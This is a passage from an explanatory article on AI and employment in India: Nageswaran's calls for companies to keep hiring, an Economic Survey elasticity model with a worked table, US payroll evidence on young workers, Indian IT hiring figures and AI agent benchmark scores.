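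His hosts were also promoting AI at the same summit, where the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII) and the computer company HP India launched a centre to speed up the "responsible adoption" of AI, especially in small and medium-sized companies. It had already trained more than 6,000 such companies in 15 cities, according to CII's *Building Trust* (2025). The organisers expected AI to improve productivity and competitiveness. This is consistent with Nageswaran's warning about jobs, since a small workshop that uses AI to find customers may well hire more people. But in its account of the event, CII quoted him on trust and deregulation and left out that warning.

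Sunil Bharti Mittal, chairman of Bharti Enterprises and a former president of the confederation, came closer to agreeing with him. Mittal said at the summit that industry was responsible for driving the country's economic agenda and "must do more to win the full trust of all stakeholders". He accepted the general point about reciprocity but did not commit anyone to keeping or hiring workers.

Nageswaran repeated this demand sixteen months later, on 15 September 2026. "The private sector must invest, must hire and must compensate fairly," he said, and he also asked companies to spend more on research, Free Press Journal reported. He added that policy "cannot be the only instrument" driving the economy, according to Business Today's *'Private sector must invest, must hire and compensate fairly'* (2026). In July, he had told a summit on global capability centres that government "can build the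 runway, but it cannot fly the plane".

By November 2026 more powerful people were making similar complaints. Prime Minister Narendra Modi questioned whether cuts in corporate tax and other reforms had led to more jobs and better wages, according to Business Today's *'Stagnation of wages...'* (2026). Anuradha Thakur, the senior finance ministry official in charge of economic affairs, told another business federation that its members needed to look into stagnant wages. IANS's *Boost wages to drive consumer demand, sustain growth momentum* (2026) reported that she also said private investment had picked up since April and that the improvement had spread across sectors. If she is right, companies have begun to invest as Nageswaran asked, which also expands their own business, but have done much less about pay.

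Five days later R. Mukundan, by then the confederation's president, urged companies to invest more, innovate and finish projects faster. Business Standard reported this under the headline *India Inc must accelerate investment, create quality jobs* (2026). Business leaders are evidently comfortable promising jobs through growth, but agreeing to leave some work to people when a machine could do it more cheaply would be a much bigger concession.

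### Danger or opportunity in the headlines

The Hindu called the January 2025 Economic Survey upbeat about AI and jobs, while Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Warns that India's Labour Market Faces a Greater Threat* led with the danger to jobs.

Both could point to passages in the AI chapter. The economists cited research in which AI assistants made customer-support staff more productive, especially the less skilled. They wrote that the history of technology "does not bend towards the replacement of humans by machines" and that forecasts of the effect on jobs might prove much too high. But they also wrote that India could not withstand long-lasting displacement, and that dismissing people's fears might be harmful. The warning about a tax comes two paragraphs later.

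The economists called mass job losses a "low probability-high impact" problem, so a reporter could find the chapter reassuring or alarming, depending on whether they noticed the probability or the impact. The Hindu's description fits the chapter's forecast better, while Outlook Business's is closer to its advice to prepare for the worst.

Coverage of the May 2025 speech varied even more. The Hindu and KNN India led with the warning about AI. Business Northeast and Deccan Chronicle led with investment and pay, and did not mention AI. IANS's *Trust, deregulation key to achieve long-term economic prosperity* (2025) concentrated on trust and deregulation, and listed AI's effect on employment as one of several priorities, along with power-sector reform and a fair distribution of income. AI was probably a fairly short part of a long speech about what the government and business owe each other,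 but that part made him known as a critic of automation.

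## The case that AI will add jobs, and the evidence so far

Other parts of the Indian government are more hopeful about AI than Nageswaran. Five days after he warned in February 2026 that coding jobs were under threat, the government's Press Information Bureau published *AI@Work* (2026), which describes India's approach as "job transformation instead of job displacement". *AI@Work* reports that the share of South Asian job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 2.9 per cent in January 2023 to 6.5 per cent in March 2025, and that such jobs paid 28 per cent more.

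These figures show that employers want AI skills, but not that they want more workers. The AI share of job advertisements also rises when a company that used to advertise for ten programmers advertises for three AI engineers instead. The officials themselves wrote that well-paid, urban, white-collar work was driving most of the growth, which does little to help people leaving farm work.

The government think tank NITI Aayog published job forecasts in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025). Its chief executive, B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, called AI "not a job destroyer but a job enhancer", provided that India trained its workers, according to People Matters' *AI to create jobs not cut them, and boost India's GDP*. The forecasts depend heavily on that condition. NITI Aayog estimates that technology services employed 7.5 to 8 million people in 2023, a higher figure than Nasscom's.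 It forecasts that this number will fall to 6 million by 2031 if India carries on as usual, or rise to 10 million if India acts quickly. Customer service, which has 2 to 2.5 million workers, would shrink to 1.8 million or grow to 3.1 million under the same two scenarios.

The think tank expects AI to take over much of the work of software testers and first-line support staff. It expects new work to come from clients' budgets outside IT, such as those for drug discovery, and from building and running AI systems. It prepared the roadmap with Nasscom and Boston Consulting Group, and its expert council included executives from Infosys and Tech Mahindra, so the industry had a large say in it. To its credit, the think tank also published the bad scenario.

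Even the good scenario would add only about 2.6 to 3.6 million jobs over eight years. That is at most 450,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of the 7.85 million non-farm jobs that the finance ministry wants annually.

Tom Orlik, chief economist of Bloomberg Economics, said in Business Standard's *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026) that AI could add as much as 0.9 percentage points to annual economic growth if it mainly makes people more productive in the jobs they have. After ten years, that would make the economy about 9 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. He also said that AI might instead replace workers and concentrate the gains among business owners, and that "we do not yet know which path will prevail", although the newspaper introduced him as expecting the first outcome.

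Nageswaran came closest to the optimists on 9 July 2026, in a speech about foreign companies' global capability centres (GCCs). He said that more than 2,000 centres employed over 2 million people, and that this workforce was moving towards 2.3 million, according to IANS's *India hosts half of the world's GCCs, emerges as second-largest hub* (2026). Outlook Business quoted him as saying that the value of a centre that only did simple tasks cheaply was "under real threat", and he advised companies to use AI to upgrade their centres. "The centres that stand still will suffer," he said, according to The Pioneer. People still have to design, test and correct AI systems, and he said that a growing share of this work was being done in India.

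In May 2025 he had stressed that companies could choose to stop short of full automation, but now he was warning them about the consequences of not changing. The two positions are consistent if AI makes existing staff more valuable, but a clerk who processes invoices does not automatically become a tester of AI systems. IANS also reported that the centres' revenue had passed $60 billion and was on track to approach $100 billion. If he meant the same few years for both revenue and jobs, revenue would rise by about two-thirds and employment by at most 15 per cent.

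### Why cheaper services could mean more jobs

The best economic argument for optimism comes from Nageswaran's own division, in Box XIII.2 of the Economic Survey 2024-25. When workers produce more per hour, each unit of a service needs less labour. But the service also gets cheaper, so customers may buy more of it. If sales grow faster than output per worker, employment rises.

The ministry's economists took this model from the American economist James Bessen, who studied US textiles, steel and cars. Automation in those industries accompanied strong job growth for nearly four decades, until employment levelled off. Bessen argued that automation destroys jobs on a large scale only once customers have as much of the product as they want. The economists also pointed to banks, which employed more people after cash machines arrived, as tellers moved into sales and advice.

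What matters is demand elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by one per cent. The economists estimated it for Indian service industries from Reserve Bank of India data for 1994 to 2023. To see what their estimates would mean for jobs, suppose that output per worker rises by a fraction *g*, wages stay the same, and companies pass the whole saving on in lower prices, so that labour's share of income is constant. If *ε* is the elasticity, then

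new employment ÷ old employment = (1 + *g*)^(*ε* − 1)

Employment grows if *ε* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The last column of the table illustrates this formula with a 10 per cent rise in productivity and is not a forecast by the ministry.

| Industry | Estimated elasticity | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1.86 | +8.5% |
| Health and social work | 1.30 | +2.9% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 1.20 | +1.9% |
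| Business services | 1.08 | +0.8% |
| Education | 0.77 | −2.2% |
| Post and telecom | 0.32 | −6.3% |

Business services, which include IT and outsourcing, are only just above the threshold for gaining jobs. The economists gave no margin of error for their figure of 1.08, and a slightly lower one would turn the gain into a loss. The result also depends on companies cutting their prices. In business services they would have to pass on about 93 per cent of the saving to customers to keep employment level, while in finance 54 per cent would be enough. The economists recognised this problem in telecoms, where a few large companies might keep the savings as profit.

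They also warned that an industry-wide average could hide losses in business process outsourcing (BPO) behind gains in the GCCs. This is a serious limitation because Nageswaran worries most about routine outsourcing. Another is that the data come almost entirely from the years before generative AI, when computers made an accounts clerk faster but could rarely do the clerk's whole job. If a machine can do the whole job, higher demand for the service may not mean more clerks.

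The model also describes demand per head within a country, while Indian IT companies sell mostly abroad. A price cut could help them win business from suppliers elsewhere, which would make demand for their work more elastic than estimated. But their rivals can buy the same AI, and clients may stop outsourcing work that has become easy.

The optimistic case needs a surge in demand, but so far the price cuts are easier to see than the extra demand. Clients are demanding that suppliers pass on the savings from AI, and older kinds of work are shrinking, according to a BNP Paribas analysis reported in IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). AI-related work is growing, but the bank expected the companies' revenue for the year to March 2027, excluding acquisitions, to be lower than the previous year's. Cheaper services may attract more buyers later,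 and a weak world economy is also holding back orders.

### Whether jobs are disappearing

A year after Box XIII.2, the ministry's economists returned to the subject in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, chapter 14 of the January 2026 Economic Survey. They wrote that early evidence had tempered the more extreme predictions and offered some near-term reassurance, especially for countries with plenty of workers. They cited Yale research that found no discernible disruption of the American labour market, and a study of Denmark in which most workers benefited.

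They also cited a 2025 paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen as showing only a "minor" difference between occupations with high and low exposure to AI. That was a poor summary, because the paper's best-known result was a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations.

The economists' own test, in Box XIV.1, was less reassuring. They chose the United States as an early indicator for India and modelled employment of non-supervisory workers in professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025. They allowed for wages, prices, interest rates and output, and checked whether the relationship changed after December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. They found that economic growth brought fewer additional jobs in these services than before, but that there was no such change in the rest of the private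 sector.

The economists did not claim that AI caused the weaker link between growth and jobs. Their estimate could reflect anything that changed in those services at the end of 2022, including the end of technology companies' pandemic hiring boom. They also found a positive coefficient for the period after 2022, and suggested that companies might be hiring staff to bring in AI. This is hard to accept, because in this kind of model the coefficient measures the change when the output variable is zero, which never happens in practice. The weaker link between growth and jobs is the sounder result, and it matters for India because the country is counting on growth to create jobs.

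Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provided better evidence in August 2026, when they updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with records from the American payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They found no widespread job losses across the economy, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had grown by about 4 per cent since November 2022.

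Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, that gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks. This matches Nageswaran's statement that AI would affect hiring more than layoffs.

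Google economists attributed the original finding to interest rates rather than AI, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that the gap had kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remained when they left out technology companies. But they reported that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute.

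In India, the five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The improvement looks larger because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) had decided in 2025 to lay off nearly 20,000 people. Gaurav Vasu, head of the research company UnearthInsight, used a lower count of 11,000 to 12,000 and saw no revival. He expected the full-year increase at these companies, which employ over a million people, to be the smallest in a decade.

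Graduate hiring varies by company. Infosys took on 8,000 graduates in the half-year and is aiming for 20,000 over the full year, and TCS expects 25,000. Wipro had hired only 1,000, but plans to at least match the previous year's 7,500. TCS took on 10,000 in the September quarter alone (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*). Together, TCS in that quarter and Infosys in the half-year hired more graduates than the total headcount growth at all five companies, so more people left than joined among all other staff.

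Neeti Sharma of the staffing company TeamLease Digital told Business Standard that layoffs were outpacing replacement hiring, particularly among people with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. She said AI was reducing the need for this routine work, while hiring for AI, cloud and cybersecurity roles was growing by about 16 per cent a year. The people losing their jobs might not have the skills for the new ones.

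This is nearly the reverse of the American pattern, in which the youngest workers lose out and experienced ones do not. It also complicates Nageswaran's warning of September 2026 that AI was eliminating entry-level jobs, since these companies are still recruiting thousands of graduates. A plausible reason is that a new graduate costs much less than a tester with ten years' experience. The figures come from only five companies and offer little evidence about smaller BPO firms or graduates whom nobody hired.

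Separating AI's effects from other causes is even harder. Economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension are also weakening demand, according to Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026). Tougher American visa rules have led Indian IT companies to use more subcontractors, who do not appear in their headcount.

Vasu noted that headcount was still growing roughly in line with revenue, which might suggest that weak demand is the real problem, but AI can produce the same pattern. Suppose ten people do a job for $100,000, and with AI eight can do it. If the client demands a price of $80,000, revenue and staff both fall by a fifth. Revenue per employee stays the same, so the accounts look as if the company had fewer orders, although AI has removed two jobs. Clients are demanding such price cuts, so comparing headcount with revenue cannot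 rule out AI as a cause.

### How much time India has

In January 2025, the ministry's economists thought India had time to prepare because AI was still "more experimental", its practical uses were unclear, and people had to supervise its work.

The Remote Labor Index directly tests part of this belief. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professionals'. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Claude Fable 5.2*, published by the American company Anthropic in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3 per cent for the company's newest model and between 18 and 21 per cent for other models in the same table.

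After that, it is difficult to call AI's practical use unclear, at least for computer work delivered to clients, which India exports in large amounts. The index does not cover call centres or the maintenance of a bank's old software, though. An agent that fails on most projects also needs someone to check its work, so the economists' point about supervision holds for now, although one person may be able to check several agents.

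NITI Aayog's forecasts also went out of date quickly. In October 2025 it estimated the productivity gain in software development at 10 to 20 per cent, based on Boston Consulting Group's observations of more than 35 pilot accounts. It also listed infrastructure operations among the areas that AI would affect least for now. A year later Sharma named infrastructure support as one of the roles where layoffs were exceeding hiring.

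The economists had stronger evidence for their argument that businesses take years to adopt new technology. Orlik expects productivity gains across India's economy in three to five years, because companies have to build AI into their systems and ways of working. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which the January 2026 Economic Survey cites, 88 per cent of organisations used AI somewhere but only 7 per cent had fully deployed it. By January 2026 the ministry's economists no longer considered AI "a distant or speculative technology". They wrote that India had to decide how fast to adopt it, since adopting it too quickly could displace workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them, while adopting it too slowly could leave companies unproductive. They proposed an AI Economic Council to set the pace of adoption.

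Such a council could do little for Indians who work for foreign clients. High-income countries, where many of the customers of India's IT companies are based, accounted for 58.4 per cent of AI use in April 2025, according to World Bank figures in the same chapter.
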